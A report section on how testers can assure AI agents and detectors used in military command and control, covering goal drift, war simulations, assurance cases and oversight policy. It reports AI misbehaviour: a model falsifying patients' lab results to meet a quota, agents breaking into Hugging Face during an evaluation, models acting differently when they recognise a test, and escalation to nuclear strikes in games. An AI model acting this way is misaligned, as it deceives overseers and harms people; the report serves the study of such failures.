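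The agent also sets its own sub-goals. Given the order "find launchers that threaten the bridge", it might decide to search the pads to the north and hold two drones in reserve. Neither decision appears in the order, and several other plans would be just as sensible, so testers have no single correct plan to compare it with. A bad sub-goal also does more damage than a bad label because later steps build on it. If an agent never corrects itself and has a 1% chance at each step of adopting a sub-goal that doesn't serve the order, it has about a 40% chance of adopting at least one such sub-goal in 50 steps. Real agents notice some of their mistakes, so testers also need to measure how often they recover.

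### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence existing testing methods can justify in such agents when armed forces use them to help direct operations. They screened 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document gave enough detail to identify what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the methods rely on.

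| What established methods assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and let one case represent each class | The agent devises new actions as it goes. Moving a repair unit and removing the unit that protects the main attack are both "reassignments" |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its own sources, and a document it retrieves may contain hostile instructions |
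| The connected tools and databases stay the same | The agent may gain new tools, or new agents to work with, after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Early differences affect every later step, so two staffs can get different plans from the same inputs |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
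| The objective stays fixed throughout the test | The agent changes its priorities without instructions |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Supply, strike and reconnaissance plans can each be sound but assume that the same forces are in different places |
| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | The agent may produce recommendations faster than an officer can check them |

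The study's main point is that a well-run test with accurate results may not support any conclusion about the system in service. For example, an agent might pass 500 test runs in March with an empty memory. By June it has three months of notes, including guesses about what earlier reports meant, and nobody has tested it with them.

Several of these assumptions were already doubtful before language models. Detectors also meet inputs that nobody listed, and two human staffs given the same problem will usually write different plans. The harder problem with agents is that the properties that weaken the assumptions often make the agents useful. For example, an authority could wipe the agent's memory every night to keep the March results valid, but the officer on the next watch would then lose the picture of the situation that the agent had built up.

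Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods. They didn't test a system, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved problems that remain open in public. Their argument shows that each assumption can fail, but measuring how often requires experiments. They cite a 2024 experiment on combining models, in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that an attacker could get unsafe outputs from a pair of models 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. Because the attacker was deliberately misusing the pair, the 43% figure doesn't apply to agents that a military staff has set up to cooperate.

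### When an agent changes its priorities

The assumption most relevant to what an agent is optimising for is that its objective stays fixed. Testers normally set the objective when they design a test and judge everything the system does against it. This is difficult when an agent breaks a task into sub-goals and revises them as it learns more, because some revisions serve the original objective and others replace it.

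In an example from Richard and colleagues, an agent passes direction between senior, middle and lower levels of command and reorders priorities as the situation changes. It might do this in response to new intelligence, as commanders want, or because it has misread their intent. The new list of priorities is the same in both cases, and lower commands reassign their units to match it. The commander therefore sees a consistent change at every level and can't tell from it why the agent reordered the priorities.

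The agent searching for launchers near the bridge could present the same puzzle. If it moves three drones from the eastern roads to the northern pads shortly after a report of launchers in the north, it may be following the order, or it may have started trying to find as many launchers as possible, which is easiest where there are pads to search.

Testers can restart the agent from the same point without the report. If it moves the drones in 36 of 40 runs with the report and 34 of 40 without it, the report made little difference and something else is causing the move. If it moves them in only 4 of 40 runs without the report, the testers have learned only that the report affects the decision, because an agent trying to find as many launchers as possible would respond to it too. To tell the two objectives apart, they need a report that calls for a different action under each, such as one that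 places six launchers in the north, all out of range of the bridge. An agent following the order should then leave the drones in the east.

To run such checks, testers need a log of each step the agent takes and a recording of everything it receives from outside. Richard and colleagues describe tools for replaying a run from these recordings, and for changing one item in an agent's memory without changing its tools or surroundings. A replay covers only what the recorder captured. Once the agent takes a different step, the recorded replies may no longer match its requests, in which case testers need a simulator to supply new ones.

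An agent's objective can also shift gradually over a long task, which researchers call goal drift. A drifting agent could pass a conflict case in the first hour and fail the same one in the thirtieth. Richard and colleagues review studies that found drift under pressure from the environment, in long contexts and during extended deliberation.

Testers can look for drift by inserting equivalent conflict cases at several points in a long run, changing the place names so that the agent can't copy its earlier answer. If the agent keeps the drones near the bridge in 38 of 40 runs at the start but only 25 of 40 after thirty hours, its behaviour has changed. It may simply have lost track of the order, which would be a capability failure. Testers can help check this by asking a copy of the agent from that point in the run to restate the order. If it restates the order correctly and still moves the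 drones, it hasn't forgotten the order. Richard and colleagues found no accepted criterion for how much drift is too much, and describe the proposed measures as early and non-standard.

### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, such as that an agent will carry out its commander's intent. They think testers could support some narrower claims if the methods mature.

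Testers might show that an agent is fit for one role under stated conditions, such as proposing drone searches in one province from five named data sources, with an officer approving every flight. This would follow the practice in automated driving, where developers declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car should work and then test it in a sample of those conditions. An army can't describe its conditions as precisely, and its opponent will try to create conditions outside the description.

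Developers might also show that they can recognise a bad sequence of actions when the final result looks fine. People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so developers increasingly use other language models as judges. Richard and colleagues report that in the first benchmark to compare such judges with human experts, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, researchers rewrote agents' reasoning but left their actions unchanged, and the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Hiding the reasoning from the judge would remove that weakness, but the reasoning is also evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Either way, an authority has to test the judge before relying on its verdicts.

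Fixed rules are easier to check. A separate program can block any command that takes a drone from another unit without an officer's approval. The program is small and works the same way whatever the agent's goals are, so testers can examine it thoroughly. But it stops only the commands that somebody thought to list, and the penalties in the story of the drone that attacked its operator had the same limit. Nobody could write a similar rule for "search where the bridge is most at risk".

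Finally, testers can measure how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs from the same starting point. They need this to interpret any change in results. If an agent completes 16 of 20 runs before an update and 13 of 20 after it, the difference could easily be chance. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

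Many of these methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. An agent could also meet all these standards and still pursue a proxy within its permitted role. The officer who approves the flights might catch that, but Richard and colleagues largely left the question of how well officers can supervise such agents to later research.

### Checking how an agent understands an order

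An agent may have the wrong objective from the start because it misunderstood the order. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a check called interpretive alignment testing. Operators write typical instructions and record what they mean by each one. A red team prepares misleading contexts, for instance with planted intelligence, false sensor readings or instructions hidden in a document. Testers then compare the agent's interpretations with the recorded meanings and calculate a score:

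$$\text{IAS} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\bigl(I_i^{\text{intended}},\, I_i^{\text{actual}}\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the number of instructions, and $d$ is a "semantic distance" that runs from 0, when the intended and actual meanings are the same, to 1. The agency buying the system sets the lowest acceptable score.

Recording the meaning in advance is a good idea for the same reason that testers should fix their predictions before running a conflict case. Giving the agent the same order in clean and manipulated contexts is also a useful invariance test. It tests for an attack that checks on the order itself would miss, because the order is genuine and the opponent has changed only how the agent reads it.

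The weak part is the measure of distance between texts. Commonly, a language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the distance between the lists is taken as the difference in meaning. "Strike the launchers after the convoy leaves" and "strike the launchers before the convoy leaves" differ by one word and concern the same things, so this method would probably place them close together. It might place a paraphrase of the first order in military jargon further away, even though the paraphrase means the same thing and the second order could kill everyone in the convoy.

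Averaging makes this worse. If an agent understands 99 orders perfectly and takes the hundredth as permission to strike a hospital, it scores 0.99 even when $d$ gives that error the maximum value of 1. If $d$ gives it 0.1, the score is 0.999. An agent that scores 0.98 in clean contexts and 0.70 in manipulated ones scores 0.84 overall if the test has equal numbers of each. The authority should see the two scores separately, along with the worst individual errors.

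Testers also have to find out how the agent understood the order. It may restate the order correctly when asked and then act differently. Its actions may also fit several interpretations, so testers can't always infer its understanding from them.

Comparing consequences would be safer. For each order, operators could record which actions it requires, permits and forbids, and testers could count the violations and grade them by severity. Testers would then only have to check whether the agent scheduled the strike before the convoy's departure. Sahoo's measure for corrections is closer to this. It divides the change in behaviour that a correction produced by the change the operator wanted. In a hypothetical example, a commander tells surveillance drones to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the instruction but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the area, so it scores 0.4.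 Testers could measure sensor time in practice.

### Simulated wars

Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each one, a single model controlled six fictional countries during 14 turns of an air war. Every turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30. The list included 15 strikes, five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

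| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Llama and Gemini were the only pair of models with a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes. The differences between models in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. The region named in the scenario made no detectable difference to civilian strikes, but Gemini made 1.8 times as many dual-use strikes when the war was in the Middle East as when it was in the South China Sea, with the rest of the scenario unchanged.

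Each simulation involved 252 choices, so a program choosing at random would have made about 42 civilian strikes. The models evidently avoided most of them. They still sometimes chose targets that the list plainly described as civilian, so a failure to recognise the target can't explain those choices. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, and acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression. All three models are also well behind current ones.

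Drinkall gave each type of civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, using cases from past conflicts. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The rise might reflect goal drift, but it might also reflect the worsening war, since an agent with an unchanged objective might answer heavier attacks with heavier strikes. Testers could put a fresh copy of the model into the late-war position with only a short summary of events. If it chose milder strikes than the copy that had played from the beginning, the long history would be a likely cause of the difference.

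*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and higher stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

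Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. In 95% of games, both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts and threats. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. These percentages come from a handful of games, and Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, which may have contributed to the difference. Even so, an authority that tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it restrained, and an opponent can create a deadline by issuing an ultimatum.

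The models' announcements also predicted their actions poorly when the stakes were highest. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84% of the time, but once a crisis had reached the nuclear level, most of its actions went further than it had announced. Testers who compared an agent's announcements with its actions only in routine work would have found it fairly reliable.

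### Breaking rules to reach a target

A planning agent is more likely to be given a quota than to face a nuclear crisis. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 tasks in which an agent is under pressure to reach a performance target and could do so by breaking a rule. In one task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The model MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients in the database, treating the real values as probable data-entry errors.

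In the current version of the benchmark, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranges from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models are at 25% or more. Claude's 80 runs covered only 40 scenarios, so it might still break a rule in as many as 8.8% of such scenarios. Other language models scored the runs, and no person verified the scores.

Li, Fung and colleagues later showed the models their own runs and asked them to judge their actions. The models called between 61% and 96% of their own violations unethical, depending on the model. This looks more like a failure of objectives than of capability, although a violation is easier to spot in a finished transcript than in the middle of a task.

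Small changes of setting also affected how often the models broke the rules. In two tasks with nearly identical statistical work, they did so in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. The rate of rule-breaking also rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, so an authority can't assume that an updated model will behave as well as the version it tested.

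None of the 40 tasks is military, but testers could easily write one that is. They might tell a staff agent that the commander needs 50 verified targets by morning and give it records that support only 30. The agent can report the shortfall or mark 20 old entries as verified. The test would be realistic if those entries were as out of date as the one for the school in Minab.

### When the model recognises the test

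These tests all assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make that assumption false. In 2025 Anthropic reported that in over 80% of runs on some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with that suspicion, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more.

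Part of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested. Anyone repeating the experiment should include a random change of the same size as a control. The figures come from a single model from 2025, and an authority needs figures for the version it is buying, from tests like its own.

A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a result. If the model recognises a share $a$ of the tests, and misbehaves at rate $m_{\text{test}}$ when it does and $m_{\text{real}}$ when it doesn't, then

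$$\text{observed rate} = a\,m_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,m_{\text{real}}$$

A model that never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise, will misbehave in 2% of tests if it recognises 80% of them. If the next version recognises 99%, the observed rate falls to 0.1% and the model appears twenty times safer, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Testers can separately examine the runs in which the model didn't mention suspecting a test, but it may recognise a test without writing so.

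Military exercises are often easy to recognise because they use invented countries and tidy documents. Testers could instead build cases from records of real staff work. They could then check whether the model can tell these cases from real work by asking it to sort a mix of test and real transcripts. If it sorts 95% correctly, testers should give little weight to a clean test result. A clean result is more credible if the model does no better than chance, though it might still pick up clues while working that it misses when reading a transcript.

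A model could also mistake a real war for an exercise. In the Vals study, GPT-6 Astra marked targets far more often when the researchers described the scene as a video game. The models in Drinkall's and Payne's simulations may also have treated the wars as fiction. If so, the results overstate how readily the models would recommend the same strikes to a real military staff. The models may also have behaved better because they suspected a safety test, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody can tell from the strike rates alone which effect was larger.

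A figure like Payne's 86% can't serve as a forecast. To turn it into one, an authority would have to know how often such crises arise, what options the real system offers, how a version adapted for military use differs, and how often officers would reject the advice. Li, Fung and colleagues likewise say that their benchmark can't estimate how often incidents will happen in service. Simulations are better for comparing things while all else stays the same, such as two models, two versions of one model, or the same crisis with and without a deadline. A single run in which an agent strikes a hospital also disproves the claim that it never would, at least in simulation.

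### Working out an agent's aims after an incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reviewed the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and reported in August that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

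Investigators in such a case have much the same problem as testers, except that they have to find conflict cases in the record rather than create them. For example, an agent that wanted the answers should search for them and use any it finds, while an agent that wanted to understand the scoring might study the grading code and ignore answers within its reach. The agents' written reasoning is also useful, but it may omit or misstate why they acted, so it is stronger evidence when their actions agree with it.

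Agents that work together may have different aims. Some may start an attack for one reason, and others may join because they were asked to in a message. Either of the aims METR compared could help an agent get a higher score, so determining which one the agents had doesn't settle what training taught them to pursue. It does affect the fix, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that were targeting the scoring program.

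A military investigator would need a similar record after an agent sent drones to the wrong place. The record would have to include the agent's messages and commands, the documents it retrieved, the officers' approvals and the contents of its memory at the time. Investigators would also need to know where each item in that memory came from, so developers have to set up the agent to record the source when it creates the item. According to Richard and colleagues, developers seldom do this. If nobody saved the memory, investigators can't restart the agent from the moment of the decision to test whether it would have sent the drones to the same place without the report it cited.

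## Deciding whether to field the system and when the evidence expires

After testing, an authority must decide whether the results justify using the system. The results are of several kinds, such as recall on staged launchers, the red team's best attack and an inspector's opinion of the weights. An assurance case is a written argument that links such evidence to a claim about the fielded system. Britain's defence standard on safety management, Def Stan 00-56, requires one kind, a safety case, which it defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

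People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. "The detector found 285 of 300 launchers on a test range" is evidence, and "the detector will find at least 90% of launchers in this province" is a claim. Somebody has to explain why launchers on the range are a good guide to launchers in the province.

### A short case for the launcher detector

Suppose conflict cases showed that the detector relied on pads, the vendor retrained it, and the authority tested the new version. The assurance case might look like this, with invented results.

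| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3, at the operators' alarm threshold, finds at least 90% of undisguised launchers, on pads or away from them, and at least 75% under the best disguise the red team found. It flags fewer than 1% of empty pads. Analysts use its alarms only to decide where to look |
| Operating envelope | One province, April to September, daylight, one satellite sensor, two types of launcher at least 20 pixels long |
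| Evidence | The detector found 294 of 300 launchers on pads, 285 of 300 away from pads and, in new trials, 240 of 300 in the red team's best disguise. It flagged 1 of 600 empty pads |
| Argument | The test scenes cover the envelope, and the results fit "flag launchers" better than any rival on the testers' list, so the detector should behave similarly on roads that nobody tested |
| Weakest link | The test vehicles were stand-ins for the opponent's launchers |
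| Residual doubt | Real launchers may look different. The head of the imagery squadron, by name, accepts this risk until 30 September |

The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which testers have shown the system to be fit for use. The claimed performance is lower than the raw scores to allow for chance. With 15 misses in 300 independent trials, the raw recall is 95%, but the true recall could be about 92%. Similarly, 240 successes in 300 trials give a raw score of 80%, but the true rate could be about 76%.

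The claim doesn't mention the learned objective, but the argument depends on it. Testers can extend the result from 300 scenes away from pads to the province's many thousands only if they have good reason to think the detector responds to the vehicle.

The weakest part of the evidence is the assumption that results from the stand-ins hold for real launchers, and more trials with stand-ins would not test it. Suppose the authority also has 12 real photographs of launchers away from pads, and the detector found 10. From these alone, the authority can conclude with 95% confidence only that recall is above 56%. Confidence in any higher figure depends on the stand-ins. If the authority sees a one-in-five chance that they are misleading, even 10,000 more trials with them can't raise its confidence in the claim much above 80%, so twenty more real photographs would be more useful.

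The person who owns the residual doubt needs the power to withdraw the detector. Otherwise the name is only there for the inquiry afterwards.

### The same evidence under a bigger claim

A vendor might prefer to use the same evidence to claim that the detector "reliably finds mobile launchers in all conditions", but none of that evidence comes from snow, darkness or other sensors. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the detector misses every launcher in snow. If 30% of encounters happen in snow, overall recall could therefore be as low as 64%, or lower still if the opponent waits for winter.

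A claim that the detector is good enough to aim weapons would also fail. Where one object in 1,000 is a launcher, about three quarters of the detector's alarms would be false even if it wrongly flagged only 3 in 1,000 of the other objects. Analysts can work with that many false alarms, but a weapon that acted on the alarms would mostly hit objects that aren't launchers.

Assurance cases can also fail because their writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An authority can reduce this risk by paying somebody independent of the vendor to challenge each step of the argument.

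### Limits, monitors and trial periods

An authority can't prove that the detector has the right objective, but it can reduce the harm a wrong one would do. An alarm on an empty pad wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time if the detector only suggests where to look, but it could kill somebody if a weapon acts on it.

Limits on a system help most when they don't depend on the part of it that is in doubt. A drone restricted to a ten-kilometre square will stay there whatever it learned in training, provided its navigation works. A rule to strike only launchers is a much weaker limit because it relies on the detector to identify them.

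Approvals need a time limit as well. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers hunting them one by one. If the approval had lapsed after 15 minutes, the swarm would have needed new approval.

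Some limits exist only in policy. The same article describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission but which operators have used with a person making the final decision to strike. A commander could remove that restriction without changing any software, so the assurance case should include the restriction in the envelope and lapse if it is removed.

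A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches a system in use and gives a warning or takes control when the system leaves agreed bounds. American F-16s have carried one since 2014. It predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls it up, without needing information about what the pilot intended. A similar monitor could enforce a drone's height and area limits, but it couldn't detect that the drone was watching the wrong pad, because a drone with the wrong goal can stay inside every limit.

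For the launcher detector, a monitor can easily check the date, sensor and snow cover against the envelope. Missed launchers are harder to monitor because they produce no alarm, so an authority that monitors only alarms might never find any. If 10,000 images arrive each day and the detector misses five launchers among them, analysts who check 200 unflagged images at random each day have about a 10% chance of finding one on any given day, and would take about ten days on average to find the first.

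Staged fielding starts with the least dangerous use. The detector might first run for three months without anybody acting on its alarms, then help analysts, and only then influence where drones fly. Each stage produces evidence from real conditions, which no test range can fully copy. But the opponent has little reason to adapt while nobody acts on the alarms, so the error rate in the first stage is likely to be lower than it will be once the opponent starts losing launchers because of the detector.

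### When the evidence expires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, already requires autonomous weapons that needed senior approval to receive it again if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A test authority could use much the same list for the detector.

| Change | What it undermines | What testers should repeat |
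|---|---|---|
| Model update | Every result, because retraining can change the learned rule | All conflict cases, including secret ones, and the red team's search |
| New theatre or season | The match between test scenes and real ones | Conflict cases on local ground, and the estimate of how common targets are |
| New sensor | Recall, false alarms and stated confidence | Trials with the new sensor on the same vehicles |
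| New enemy tactic | The worst-case figure | Trials of that tactic, then a new search by the red team |
| New use, such as aiming weapons | The limits that made errors tolerable | The whole case |

The word "substantially" in the directive is difficult to apply. A vendor may sincerely describe an update as minor when it isn't. As an inexpensive check, testers can run the old and new versions on the same 300 conflict cases. If the versions agree on every case, their disagreement rate on such cases is probably below 1%. If they disagree on 20, the update wasn't minor. This check catches changes only in situations the testers have thought of, so it can justify a short interim approval but not a permanent one.

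An authority also has to know when a system has been updated. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would prevent a contractor from secretly replacing the model behind a planning agent, but the agent's behaviour could still change because of what it stores in memory.

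Evidence should also have an expiry date, because conditions may change without anyone noticing. If an opponent adopts a new tactic, the first sign may be fewer alarms, which could equally mean that there are fewer launchers.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 uses some of these ideas to make approvals faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Both rules seem sensible if somebody is watching for material changes. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported.)

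Officials must also use another service's test results to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat, which could save months of duplicated work. But the same drone can be much harder to recognise over a city than over a desert, so officials should compare operating envelopes as well as threats.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

When other evidence is weak, armed forces usually rely on a person to check the system's output. That check can fail, as it did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the three people aboard.

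Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this class were very broad, because they covered missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado was descending towards the battery and did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

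The software used "descends towards the radar and gives no friendly reply" as a proxy for "enemy missile". Engineers had written this rule, so machine learning didn't cause the accident, but the crew faced the same problem as the reviewer of a learned system. They could see the software's classification and the data behind it, but not the aircraft itself. The board also found that training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed, but a habit of waiting would be dangerous against real missiles.

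The F/A-18 case involved a different failure of control. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer who saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile told a battery to ready its launchers, intending to decide afterwards whether to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have made about four such mistakes, compared with nine real missiles.

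### What a reviewer can catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator. Those without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, compared with only 59% for those whose aid did not report the events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Trained soldiers may do better than these students, although the Patriot crew were also trained.

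Reports about Maven suggest that time pressure adds to the problem. Bloomberg's 2024 investigation quoted a user who could approve 80 targets an hour with the system, compared with 30 without it. He described the process as "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that rate he had 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. One user's description doesn't establish that he was careless or that his approvals were wrong, since good suggestions ought to be quicker to check.

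In a hypothetical case where 5% of suggestions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 80 an hour sees four wrong ones. If the reviewer is hurried and catches only half, two get through every hour. At 30 an hour, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets one through about every three hours.

Whether a reviewer can catch an error also depends on how the system fails. An analyst who looks at a clear image can reject an alarm on an empty pad. But if the detector relies on pads and misses a launcher on a road, it raises no alarm, so even an analyst who must approve every alarm never receives that image.

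A system with the wrong objective can also make suggestions that each look reasonable. If the planning agent has learned to find as many launchers as possible instead of protecting the bridge, each drone flight it proposes still goes somewhere launchers might well be. An officer who approves the flights one at a time may find nothing to reject, because the fault is in the flights the agent doesn't propose. To notice it, the officer would have to see the whole allocation of drones and the alternatives the agent didn't choose.

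A reviewer also can't correct a false record by consulting the same record, as the outdated database entry for the school in Minab showed. Reviewers can add protection only if they have time, the power to refuse and some information that didn't come through the system.

An authority can test this by planting wrong suggestions among real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones reviewers reject. The planted errors should be rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for objects that were present in either half the images or 1% of them. People missed 7% of the objects when they were common and 30% when they were rare. An exercise in which half the suggestions are wrong will therefore probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in service.

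### What the rules require

The Department of Defense directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A red team's search is the natural evidence for this demanding performance standard. The weapon must also complete engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions, or stop or ask for further input. This requirement concerns the intended objective, but testers can satisfy it by observing behaviour. The directive also requires technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain, which gives testers grounds for asking how a weapon selects targets, but it doesn't require them to compare the intended objective with rival objectives the weapon might be pursuing.

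The directive also doesn't cover unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't cover the launcher detector as long as the detector only advises analysts. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

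Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, don't need the directive's senior review. Having an operator approve each target can therefore exempt a weapon from that review. If the operator approves nearly every target the system proposes, the exemption has little justification.

In June, the White House ordered an update of the directive by 3 September. No revised text seems to be public yet. The June memorandum comes closer than the directive to addressing objectives. It requires AI systems to be "steerable" and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". It also defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. Taken literally, the definition of steerability would require evidence about the learned objective. But a vendor could also satisfy it by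 showing that a model follows instructions, and language models have often followed instructions while exploiting the tests that score them. The standard testing methods that the memorandum ordered for national security will matter more than the definition.

The Pentagon's December 2024 manual for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems is mainly about performance. Like other operational tests, the ones it describes focus on whether a system is effective, suitable and survivable in realistic use. The Defense Innovation Unit's March 2026 call for an automated test system set no standard for passing. A test system of that kind could produce evidence about objectives if testers filled it with conflict cases.

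Britain requires a safety argument for a stated use, which is the right form for a claim about a learned system. Its 2022 policy on military AI also requires that relevant people appropriately understand systems and their outputs, and JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts that policy into practice. NATO's principles of responsible use call for well-defined uses, with testing and assurance throughout a system's life, and its revised 2024 strategy calls for shared testing arrangements across the alliance. The British requirement for understanding and NATO's principle of explainability could both cover the learned objective, but neither specifies what evidence would be enough. A contractor could therefore offer as evidence attribution maps that don't depend on what the network learned.

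### Whether anyone applies them

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. It surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some at an early stage. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable percentage, but the answers about monitoring are worrying because, without monitoring, nobody may notice that a system has left its operating envelope.

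As of February, the office responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete. A separate GAO review found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how widely and deeply the Pentagon's chief operational tester could oversee weapons. A stopped support contract had also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

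Testing could also become less independent. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, on a new Pentagon effort to field autonomous systems quickly, lists one joint task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A body that has to deploy systems quickly has a reason to be satisfied with its own tests, although it may also understand better than outsiders how soldiers will use the systems.

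### The dispute over speed

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that aims to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding imperfectly aligned systems. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, a Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows delivery. In remarks carried by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers the department now treats as operational risks.

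The board can't waive requirements that Congress has put into law, including the operational tests that major weapons programmes must complete before full production. But much AI software isn't a major weapons programme, so its testing may depend on rules that the board can waive.

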